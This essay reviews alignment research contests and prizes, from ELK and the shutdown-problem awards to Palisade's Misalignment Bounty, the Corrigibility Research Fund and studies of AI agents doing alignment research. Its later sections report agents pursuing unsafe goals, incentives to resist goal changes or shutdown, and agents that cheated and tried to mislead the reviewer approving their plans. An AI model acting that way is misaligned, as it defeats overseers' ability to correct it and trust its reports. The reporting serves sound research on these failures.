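| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Alignment researcher and co-author of Marcus Hutter | An AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential threat |
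| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Health economist | Headline estimates of AI risk hide how uncertain each step of the argument is |

Economists won or shared half the money, a much better result than people from outside alignment and machine learning had in the other contests. They already had some connection to the funder, since they published on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the funder's grantees write, but they brought methods from economics.

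Halperin, Mazlish and Chow started from a standard model of interest rates. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have little reason to save, and if they expect to be dead, they have even less. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. In a simple version of the model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 0.5 percent, γ is 1, and people expect growth of 1 percent and no catastrophe. The rate is then 1.5 percent, close to what long-term American bonds paid after inflation in early 2023. If people expected AI to raise growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 30.5 percent. If they instead expected 1 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of extinction each year,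 it would be 11.5 percent. Since actual rates were low, investors evidently expected neither. They may have been wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could have made a lot of money.

Bates adapted a method that other researchers had used to explain why nobody has detected alien civilizations. Forecasters often estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. Suppose there are three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. Using the average of 50 percent for each step gives a risk of 12.5 percent. But of the eight possible combinations, seven give a risk of about 8 percent or less, and one gives 73 percent. On this view, we probably live in a fairly safe world, with a small chance that we live in a very dangerous one. The average risk is still 12.5 percent, so a funder who cares about the overall chance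 of catastrophe has no reason to revise that estimate. The argument is more useful for deciding what to study, because it shows the value of finding out which kind of world we are in.

At least five of the six winning entries argued that AI is less dangerous, or further away, than many people in Open Philanthropy's circle believed. Rewarding essays for changing the judges' minds probably favours such entries, because even an excellent argument for what the judges already think won't change their minds.

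Schukraft does not report that any entry changed the funder's estimates. The judges did not endorse every conclusion, and they liked some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. Schukraft adds that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The contest was supposed to reward persuasion, but the judges also rewarded clarity. Without published probabilities from before and after the contest, outsiders can't tell how much the entries changed the judges' views.

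The contest also rewarded some work it hadn't prompted. It accepted anything published since the day the Future Fund announced its prize, and at least three of the winning essays were online before March 2023. Some of these may have been written for the earlier prize, or for the successor that Open Philanthropy had said it was planning.

Open Philanthropy gave its largest single award, $75,000, to work from outside the contest, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting debated threats to humanity. The median AI risk specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Schukraft calls the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but by the time of the award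 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

### Examples of agents misbehaving

Palisade Research, whose staff ran the shutdown tests that Thorstad discusses, wanted evidence instead of arguments. For five weeks in August and September 2025, it offered a bounty for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. The prizes totaled $3,750, less than the smallest full prize in ARC's contest.

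Each entrant supplied instructions for an agent and a sealed software environment for it to work in. Palisade ran its own agent in every environment, had a language model search the records for real misalignment, and then had people review the cases and choose the winners. Palisade could rerun a case, so the entrant did not have to convince anyone that the behaviour happened, but the reviewers still had to decide whether it mattered. Their eight criteria included novelty, plausibility, a threat that non-experts could easily grasp, and "viral potential", since the prize was meant to raise public awareness of the risks.

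One criterion was that the misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompting, but entrants could keep adjusting a case until it met the criteria. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from finding misbehaviour nobody was trying to produce. They didn't test whether small changes to the instructions would make the misbehaviour disappear. The bounty shows that outside contributors can find such cases, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

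Unlike ARC and the organizers of the AI Alignment Prize, Palisade published the submissions, so other researchers can examine the entries the judges did not choose. It did not report the entrants' professions or experience. The dataset has a separate folder for "selected participants", who won at least two of the nine awards, but Turtayev and colleagues do not explain who they were or how Palisade chose them.

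### Puzzles that a machine can mark

The ARC Prize, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, is for AI systems that solve a type of visual puzzle. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI tests shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, in which at least two people without special training had solved each puzzle.

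A program can mark an ARC Prize answer by comparing two grids, so extra entries hardly add to the work of judging. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in a little over seven months. If a person had spent ten minutes on each entry, the marking would have taken more than 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The Alignment Research Center had trouble applying a consistent standard to 197 proposals.

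Automatic marking also let teams test and revise their programs without having to convince a judge that an idea worked. A team could see its score on one set of hidden puzzles, change its program and try again, so the average team entered about ten times. The organizers kept another 120 puzzles for the final ranking so that teams could not win by tuning their programs to the first set. Participation stayed at about the previous year's level, whereas entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from round to round.

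Teams could also build on one another's work, because the organizers publish the winning solutions. The leading team in 2025, from the chip company Nvidia, scored 24 percent with a system that extended a winning entry from 2024. The team behind that earlier entry came second with a new design that scored 16.5 percent. Both teams had a lot of experience training models, as one would expect from OpenAI's view of alignment, though solving grid puzzles is a machine-learning task to begin with.

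The organizers also gave prizes for papers and received 90 submissions, up from 47 in 2024. The first prize was $50,000, twice the first prize for the highest score. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a very small network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The network has only 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas large language models have billions. It solved 8 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far fewer than the leading team's system. Judging entries only by score would have missed what was interesting about the network, so even in this contest the organizers relied on human readers to find promising ideas.

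Nobody won the grand prize in 2025. Chollet and colleagues thought that reaching the required accuracy was now mostly a matter of engineering, but that doing so cheaply still needed new ideas. In late 2025 they verified a score of 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for software that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31 percent by itself. Poetiq's system doesn't qualify for the grand prize because it relies on a commercial model, and the prize is for an open system that others can reproduce. Anyone can still compare its score with the others, whereas there is no comparable way to see how close anyone is to solving the shutdown problem.

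### Prizes for finished research

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, began awarding prizes in 2026 for work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment research, provided the money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, houses the fund. Harms's *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* promises at least $200,000 for the year, about half in prizes and half in grants.

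Harms looks for good papers and posts, and anyone can suggest one, so nobody has to enter for a prize. Harms argues that a funder can judge finished work more reliably than a plan, that researchers don't have to spend time on an application, and that a prize may attract more effort per dollar than a grant. Harms would like investors to take on some of the researcher's financial risk by paying for work early in return for a share of any later prize.

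*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes awards of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, shared among about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. The average was around $3,000 per person, though the sums varied widely. Harms plans to give more than $60,000 in December.

Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a 2025 paper on what he calls a corrigibility transformation. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 units of reward if it keeps its present goal and 4 if people change it. It would give up anything less than 6 units to prevent the change. Hudson's method has the agent predict what it would earn if it could block changes without giving up any reward, and gives it that much reward when it accepts them. The agent gets 10 either way and has nothing to gain by resisting. The method resembles Stuart Armstrong's earlier idea of compensating an agent for being shut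 down, but Hudson also extended it to new agents that the first one creates. He tested it in simple grid worlds.

Harms considers this perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, but does not think any of the year's publications greatly improved our understanding of corrigibility. The prizes reward good work in a small subfield, and Harms warns readers not to take the exact amounts too seriously, since they reflect one person's opinion.

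Harms deliberately passed over seven major contributors: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong, John Wentworth and Wei Dai. Harms had little money to give and preferred recent work by people who were clearly active on the topic and had not already "made it". Yudkowsky and Soares were presumably ineligible anyway, because the fund excludes current MIRI staff. Armstrong and Dai had won the AI Alignment Prize, and Christiano, Soares and Wentworth had helped to judge earlier contests. A funder who chooses the winners directly can leave out established names. The AI Alignment Prize had promised to reward the best entries, and some potential entrants stayed away because they thought they couldn't compete with those names.

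Choosing winners this way depends on the funder noticing the work. Harms admits missing Hudson's paper when it came out, even though Hudson had co-written a long 2023 paper on alignment with Evan Hubinger, a well-known researcher in the field. A good paper by someone with no such connections could easily go unread, especially if it appeared in an economics or philosophy journal.

A retroactive prize also can't have caused the work it rewards. It can affect only later work, and only if people expect more prizes. Harms hopes to make the awards regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for them every year, which is similar to what one commenter recommended when the AI Alignment Prize closed. But the fund has no guaranteed income after 2026.

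### Paying before the work

The fund's grants went to a different group of people. By the August 2026 deadline, Harms had received more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* lists eight awards, worth $132,000.

| Recipient | Background | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | Graduate student, new to the field | Test whether open models can learn corrigibility as their only goal | $35,000 |
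| Jared Glover | Founder of a robotics company | Study how language models represent corrigibility internally | $20,000 |
| Florian Dietz | Independent alignment researcher | Give models a separate channel for reporting their own misbehaviour | $20,000 |
| Rubi Hudson | Founder of a new alignment research group | Study incentives to choose reversible actions | $20,000 |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | Philosophy graduate with experience in the AI industry; economist at Princeton | Define corrigibility mathematically | $20,000 |
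| Alfaxad Eyembe | AI engineer in Tokyo | Make games that illustrate corrigibility | $12,500 |
| Ben Saudek | Undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy | Train a small-scale corrigible model and continue conceptual work | $3,000 |
| Nick R. | Physician with experience in palliative care | Study cases in which an AI overrides a person's decision for their own good | $1,500 |

Only Dietz and Hudson were established alignment researchers. The other seven people received $92,000, about 70 percent of the money. A physician with no research to show could not have won one of the fund's prizes, but could get a small grant to try doing some. Harms thinks there is a good chance that the less established recipients won't produce much of importance, but accepts this because bringing in outsiders is one of the fund's main purposes.

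Harms still found outsiders hard to judge. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms rates about 75 percent of the applications as unpromising and says an applicant's record is often more informative than the application. Relying on records keeps money among people already known, so Harms's ideal candidate is a relative outsider who was interested in corrigibility before there was money in it. Kahn and Saudek fit that description. Both had written to Harms after hearing a podcast interview and had been discussing the subject for months.

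Language models have made the problem worse. Harms counts an obviously AI-written application against the applicant, partly because some people seem to have told their AI agents to go and find money. This may exclude a brilliant newcomer who doesn't know how to write a convincing proposal, and Harms sees no way around it. Harms also used an AI model, Claude, as a second reader for 93 applications. The two gave the same rating 73 percent of the time, but rejecting every application would have matched Harms's ratings slightly more often.

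Many applicants to the open call for grants wanted to test whether current language models behave incorrigibly, which Harms considers easy to show and not very interesting. Although the funder wanted conceptual work, almost nobody proposed philosophical research, a mathematical definition, or a study of whether training an AI to be corrigible might harm it.

Feedback improved some proposals. Several recipients sent much better versions after Harms more or less turned down their early ones. Wang and Liu's first proposal was marginal, but after Harms pressed them to think harder about corrigibility, Liu became absorbed in the problem and they wrote a far more promising one. Harms doubts they will find a satisfactory definition, but hopes one or both will move into alignment research full time.

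Governments can do this on a much larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from an international group of public bodies, companies and charities. It has since announced its first 60 grants and another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. By comparison, the AI Alignment Prize, ARC's contest and the AI Alignment Awards together paid out about $400,000. A complexity theorist or an economist with an Alignment Project grant can spend months learning about the problem before having to propose an answer.

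## What the contests have in common and where they differ

The three main contests drew a little over 400 entries and paid out about $400,000 between them.

| | AI Alignment Prize (2017–2018) | ARC's ELK prize (2022) | AI Alignment Awards (2022–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | About 100 | 197 | 118 |
| Full prizes | 17 (about 17%) | 32 (about 16%) | 7 (about 6%) |
| Money paid | $60,000 | $274,000 | $66,000 or $67,000 |
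| Top prize offered | At least $5,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Top prize paid | $7,500 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Winners from outside alignment, so far as known | None, though Turner came close | Possibly a few, including Marks and Jermyn | None |
| Winners from outside machine learning, so far as known | Unclear; MIRI's winners worked mainly on mathematical theory | Marks (mathematics), Jermyn (astrophysics) | Thornley and de Font-Reaulx (philosophy) |

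The contests' success rates are hard to compare because some are based on the number of people and others on the number of entries. For one of its four rounds, the AI Alignment Prize reported how many people entered rather than how many entries it received. ARC counted proposals, and one person could send several, but ARC promised each entrant little more than their best proposal would have earned alone. People who sent several proposals therefore lowered the share of proposals that won, even though their own chance of winning was no worse. In ARC's first batch, 25 people sent 30 proposals, and the seven winners ARC named made up 28 percent of the entrants.

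The contests also chose winners differently. ARC paid for any proposal that survived the counterexamples ARC knew of, however many proposals did. The Awards ranked their entries, and their draft rules called for at least three final prizes for each problem. The Awards' lower rate of prizes therefore isn't evidence that their entries were worse.

ARC's largest award was 40 percent of the maximum it offered, and the Awards' largest was 16 percent. By the organizers' standards, then, some entries were good but none was outstanding.

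### Who won, and with what

Most of the winners with known backgrounds already had ties to alignment research. This is clearest for the AI Alignment Prize, but roughly a third of the people ARC named had also worked on alignment, won an earlier prize or commented on the ELK report before it came out.

The lists of winners don't show whether insiders had a higher success rate than outsiders, because no organizer has published how many entrants were insiders. Suppose 165 people entered ARC's contest, and insiders won 10 of the 32 prizes. If 20 of the entrants were insiders, half of them won, compared with 15 percent of the outsiders. If 80 were insiders, only about 13 percent of them won, compared with 26 percent of the outsiders.

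Four of the AI Alignment Prize's five first prizes went to work that described or classified problems. Garrabrant classified the ways a measure can fail. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised Everitt and Hutter for a rigorous account of possible sources of misalignment that tied together earlier research. Kosoy's essay explained which problems she was working on and why. Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* described the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Only Turner's entry proposed a method, a penalty on side effects.

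In the Awards, Snyder proved that two reasonable conditions conflict, and Thornley proved two theorems about why shutdown is difficult before proposing a way around them. Nate Soares, who judged both, said that impossibility results "have a history of revealing paths forwards" because they show which constraints matter (reported by Orpheus16 and Olive Branch). ARC mainly wanted training strategies, and none it received is known to have led to further progress.

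One reason for this pattern may be that a person can finish a classification or a proof in a few weeks, and a judge can tell whether it is good by reading it. A proposed solution takes longer to develop, and judges often can't tell whether it would work. Turner's penalty and Thornley's training method are exceptions. Both were proposed solutions that led to experiments, and their inventors kept working on them for years.

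Only a few entries visibly drew on the winner's home discipline. Thornley used philosophers' and economists' research on options that an agent cannot rank, and de Font-Reaulx used an old philosophical account of why people want things. In Open Philanthropy's contest, economists applied a model of interest rates. None of the families of proposals that ARC described draws on number theory or astrophysics, although people from both fields won prizes. One entrant with long experience in machine learning and alignment wrote a proposal in about an hour, and felt that their background had helped much more with understanding the ELK report than with thinking of the proposal.

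Some readers of ARC's announcement tried to apply knowledge from other fields. A self-described newcomer suggested fitting the diamond with a chip that constantly sends cryptographically signed, timestamped messages. Another reader asked how the problem differed from a "man in the middle" attack, in which someone secretly alters messages between two parties. A third proposed using reflected light to distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one.

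These are sensible ideas for guarding a diamond, but ARC invented the vault to illustrate a problem about honesty. One reader reported that the robber had confused a whole discussion group, since the danger ARC had in mind came from the AI itself. The example made the problem easy to explain, but it misled people from other fields about which of their skills would be useful.

### Five explanations for the modest results

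The problems may be too hard for a few weeks of work. This explanation fits ELK best, because ARC had spent about nine months on it before judging the contest and hasn't solved it since. One commenter on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* liked the contests but would have been surprised if much came of them, for the same reason. Rethink Priorities relays a description of an ideal contest problem as one that matters for the hardest parts of alignment but lets researchers start contributing without first adopting an unusual worldview. There may be few such problems.

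The Awards are partial evidence against this explanation. Thornley produced two theorems and a testable proposal for them, so people can evidently make a useful start within months. Difficulty also explains the shortage of newcomers only if existing knowledge saves a lot of time. It probably does, since Karnofsky expected most ELK entrants to spend more than half their time understanding the rules.

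Limited publicity is another possible explanation. The organizers of the AI Alignment Prize and the Awards relied heavily on LessWrong and its readers' contacts, so an economist or a complexity theorist could easily have missed both contests. ELK is evidence that publicity isn't the whole explanation, because it had more coverage and attracted many beginners, yet the proposals were still very similar. But that coverage was also mostly on sites whose readers were already interested in AI, so ELK tested whether beginners would bring new ideas, not whether specialists from distant fields would.

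Better advertising might not be enough to reach those specialists. Rethink Priorities reports that the Center for AI Safety found from earlier prizes that participation depended heavily on whether a problem belonged to mainstream research, and took this as a reason to wait for a well-cited paper on a topic before offering a very large prize for it. The ELK contest was based on a new technical report, and the shutdown contest on a 2015 paper little known outside alignment.

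The prizes may also have been too small for established academics. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal. If a typical proposal took 25 hours, in the middle of the range Karnofsky gave for his own entries, an entrant could expect about $56 an hour, with a high chance of getting nothing. The lowest salary ARC was advertising at the time was equivalent to about $75 an hour. The AI Alignment Prize paid an average of about $600 per entry, which is less than $4 an hour for someone who thought a winning entry would take a month.

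A higher maximum prize did not reliably attract more entrants. The Awards offered twice ARC's maximum and received fewer entries, even though they covered two problems. Marcus Hutter, an established academic, shared a $5,000 first prize in the AI Alignment Prize, although he already worked on related questions. Open Philanthropy's contest is better evidence that larger sums help. It awarded two first prizes of $50,000, and economists did well, but its questions also suited economists.

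Rethink Priorities guessed that a much larger prize, of up to $1 billion, would attract about 175,000 hours of research if it were reasonably successful. That is around 5 percent of all the time people had spent on AI safety until then. It doubted that a $1 billion prize would bring in many more entries than one of $100 million. Even at $100 million, each hour would cost about $570, roughly ten times my estimate for ELK. Rethink Priorities based its guesses on the Millennium Prizes in mathematics, which have far more academic prestige.

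Judges might have rewarded entries that shared their own view of the problem. ARC told entrants which approaches it found promising, and most proposals took those approaches. The Awards' final panel had three alignment researchers, and an idea that was new to one of them had a close precedent in earlier AI research. The machine-learning researcher Sam Bowman criticized the original panel and compared the Awards with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping to run. He thought that contest's partly quantifiable criteria, larger and more diverse panel, and extra reviewers solved at least some of the problem.

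The AI Alignment Prize is the best evidence against this explanation. It set no problem and accepted technical, philosophical and strategic work, yet its winners were closer to the field than those of the other contests. Its judges also rewarded work they disagreed with. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) wrote in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they weren't fans of John Maxwell's overall proposal but gave him $2,000 because they found its philosophical ideas intriguing. The Awards honoured a conventional machine-learning paper, and Open Philanthropy rewarded essays that argued against its own views.

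Finally, people outside the field may not have many useful ideas about these problems. The strongest evidence for this is ELK, where many attempts produced few approaches that ARC hadn't considered. Thornley's entry counts against it, because the idea of training an agent to leave some options unranked came from outside machine learning and proved testable. But Thornley may already have known alignment researchers, so the entry is better evidence that other disciplines can contribute than that people with no connection to the field can.

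The contests also missed people who had ideas but didn't submit them. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies for ELK after two hours of reading. They seemed so easy to come up with that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding, and felt uncomfortable submitting them for fear of wasting ARC's time. The strategies may well have been familiar, but OpenAI hoped to bring this sort of person into alignment, and ARC had done more than most organizers to encourage hesitant entrants.

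I think difficulty is the most important of the five explanations, since neither the organizers nor the entrants have solved the problems. Publicity and pay probably did more than difficulty to determine who entered. A lack of outside ideas would produce much the same results, and we can't rule it out because the contests reached so few people in other disciplines.

### What else the organizers got for their money

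Some winners, including Marks and Hilton, went on to do alignment research, though they might have done so anyway. Other entrants got practice. One Awards entrant wrote under the results that entering had been worth it because it forced them to read more about how complex alignment is. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky hoped for a wider benefit of this kind. He thought the general standard of reasoning about AI risk would rise if more people spent time trying to think as ARC's researchers did.

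ARC also published a list of failed approaches, with a counterexample for each. Newcomers can use it to avoid spending weeks on a method that ARC already knows how to break, and readers have used it to question ARC's reasoning. By contrast, the AI Alignment Prize drew attention only to its winners, and the Awards published the winning entries and the judges' comments but no survey of what the other entrants had tried.

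One critic of the ELK report thought the report had strongly influenced how a new group of researchers approached alignment, partly because of the contest and partly because few other concrete problems were available. The critic thought ARC should have explained more clearly why it believed ELK was a core part of the alignment problem.

Running the three main contests took expert time as well as money, but none of the organizers has published a count of hours. The best figures come from a smaller contest for students, which a student at the University of California, Berkeley, ran in 2022. It was for clear explanations of existing alignment research and received 48 entries. The organizer spent 60 to 80 hours on it and other people spent about 70, including time for publicity and fundraising, for a total of about three hours per entry. At that rate, ARC, which had two researchers, would have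 needed nearly 600 hours for ELK's 197 proposals, or almost four months of one person's full-time work.

This may overstate the time a large contest takes, because publicity doesn't take four times as long for four times as many entries. On the other hand, an explanation of a published paper should be easier to judge than a new idea. Even so, the student contest's judges often disagreed. Two judges scored each entry, and both rated it above their own average in 19 of the 48 cases. Random scoring would have produced about 12 such cases. One entry won $500 because somebody recorded a score wrongly.

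The Awards saved senior researchers' time by limiting each summary to 500 words and having junior judges read the entries first. But the junior judges may reject an unusual idea before anyone who could recognize its value sees it.

Nobody seems to have compared prizes directly with fellowships or training programmes as ways to bring people in. The student contest suggests that prizes can work together with such programmes. Five of its entries came from Berkeley, most from people who had never been involved with the local effective altruism group, which ran the contest. Nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had found the contest through flyers. A few of the newcomers later joined reading groups or attended social events. The person who wrote the winning explanation was judged to be at about the right level for MATS, the training programme that Marks joined.

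The Corrigibility Research Fund offers the closest thing to a comparison between prizes and grants, since Harms awarded both on the same subject in the same year. The grants, unlike the prizes, went mostly to newcomers. Harms had intended this, so the difference is weak evidence about prizes in general. A contest can be a cheap way to find out that someone is interested and capable, but it doesn't give them the months of income and mentoring they need to become a researcher.

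### When AI agents also have ideas

Contests pay people for ideas, which AI agents can now produce cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared methods devised by AI agents with methods from 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea for reducing a particular fault in a small language model, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own.

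The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Other agents first surveyed the literature. Then, for up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, saw its score and shared the result with the others.

Three to five tests measured each fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

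share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The final score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method can't do well if it neglects one of the tests. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a final score of 0.4, while their ordinary average is 0.57. A method that makes no improvement on one of the tests gets a final score of zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

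The researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven faults. For every fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents could overtake the best human idea for about $130, not counting the cost of training the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

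The agents had two large advantages. They could learn from their scores, while the researchers submitted an idea and never got to improve it. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per fault, compared with about four human ideas. If all these methods had been equally likely to come first, one of the agents' methods would have won about 97 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is still bad news for contests on measurable problems, because entrants, like the 28 researchers, often submit one idea and get no chance to improve it.

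Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They gave one human idea to each of 30 new runs and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team different human ideas didn't help either.

However, all the agents had read the survey, which summarized years of human research. In a single trial without it, the share closed on one fault fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This is weak evidence that the agents benefited from human ideas, even though a researcher's extra suggestion added nothing measurable to what was already in the literature.

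Like the ELK entrants, the agents tended to arrive at similar ideas. Of their methods for correcting a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 percent trained the model on its own better answers, following an earlier paper. When another AI model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, it rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ideas, and they scored at least as well as before. In a separate behavioural test, one of the two more novel methods did much better and the other did worse.

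Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, dealt with a problem somewhat closer to ELK, getting the most out of a strong model when its teacher is weaker. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the strong model's lost performance in seven days. After five more days, AI agents had recovered 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000. But the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. In Chen and colleagues' later study, an agent did much better on a production-grade model, training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to score 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version.

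All these tasks had scores, so the agents could find out within about an hour whether an idea worked. ELK has no such score, so they would have to persuade a person or another model. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of the 39 an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. In a contest without a score, a misled judge might give such an entry a prize.

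### Rules for entries written with AI

The time needed for judging also becomes a bigger problem. If ARC had received 1,601 proposals for ELK and spent half an hour on each, reading them would have taken about 800 hours. An entrant with a few AI agents could now generate that many proposals in days.

In 2017, the AI Alignment Prize required entrants to write their own entries (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*). At the time, this was mainly a rule against submitting other people's work. Organizers now have to decide how much of the writing and thinking an AI may do, and their rules differ widely.

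The Berggruen Prize, an open philosophy essay competition, has one of the strictest rules on AI use. Noema's *The 2026 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition Topic* forbids entrants to use generative AI to create content or replace original thought. They may use it to correct grammar, to translate an essay they wrote in another language, or to provide examples if the essay is about AI. They must disclose every use on the front page or face disqualification. Enforcement depends largely on entrants' honesty, since judges can't reliably tell whether an argument came from the entrant or an AI.

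ARC's 2026 contest on predicting the output of neural networks has almost the opposite rule. In *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, AIcrowd welcomes programs developed with language models and says it will use the leaderboard to judge which approaches work best. A computer scored the entries, so each team could submit up to 50 a day. For the second phase, AIcrowd cut the limit to 10 and tightened the rules on what the programs could do.

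People still judge ARC's separate prizes for algorithmic ideas, and the use of AI matters more there. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* base the award on how much a method improves understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in methods that rely on finely tuned constants or on opaque code optimized by a language model. Entrants may use as much AI as they like, but ARC has to be able to learn something from the result. This seems a better rule for conceptual work than a ban on AI, because judges can check whether they understand an idea but not who or what produced it. But it doesn't reduce the number of entries they have to read.

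Thornley, who won the largest prize in the Awards, is now running the *AI philosophy competition* with Zachary Goodsell. It closed to entries on October 31, 2026, and offers $11,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for creative methodologies. One reader wanted to see whether the winning methods would make AI better at philosophy in general or only patch weaknesses that AI companies are likely to fix anyway. The organizers expect to announce the results at the end of January.
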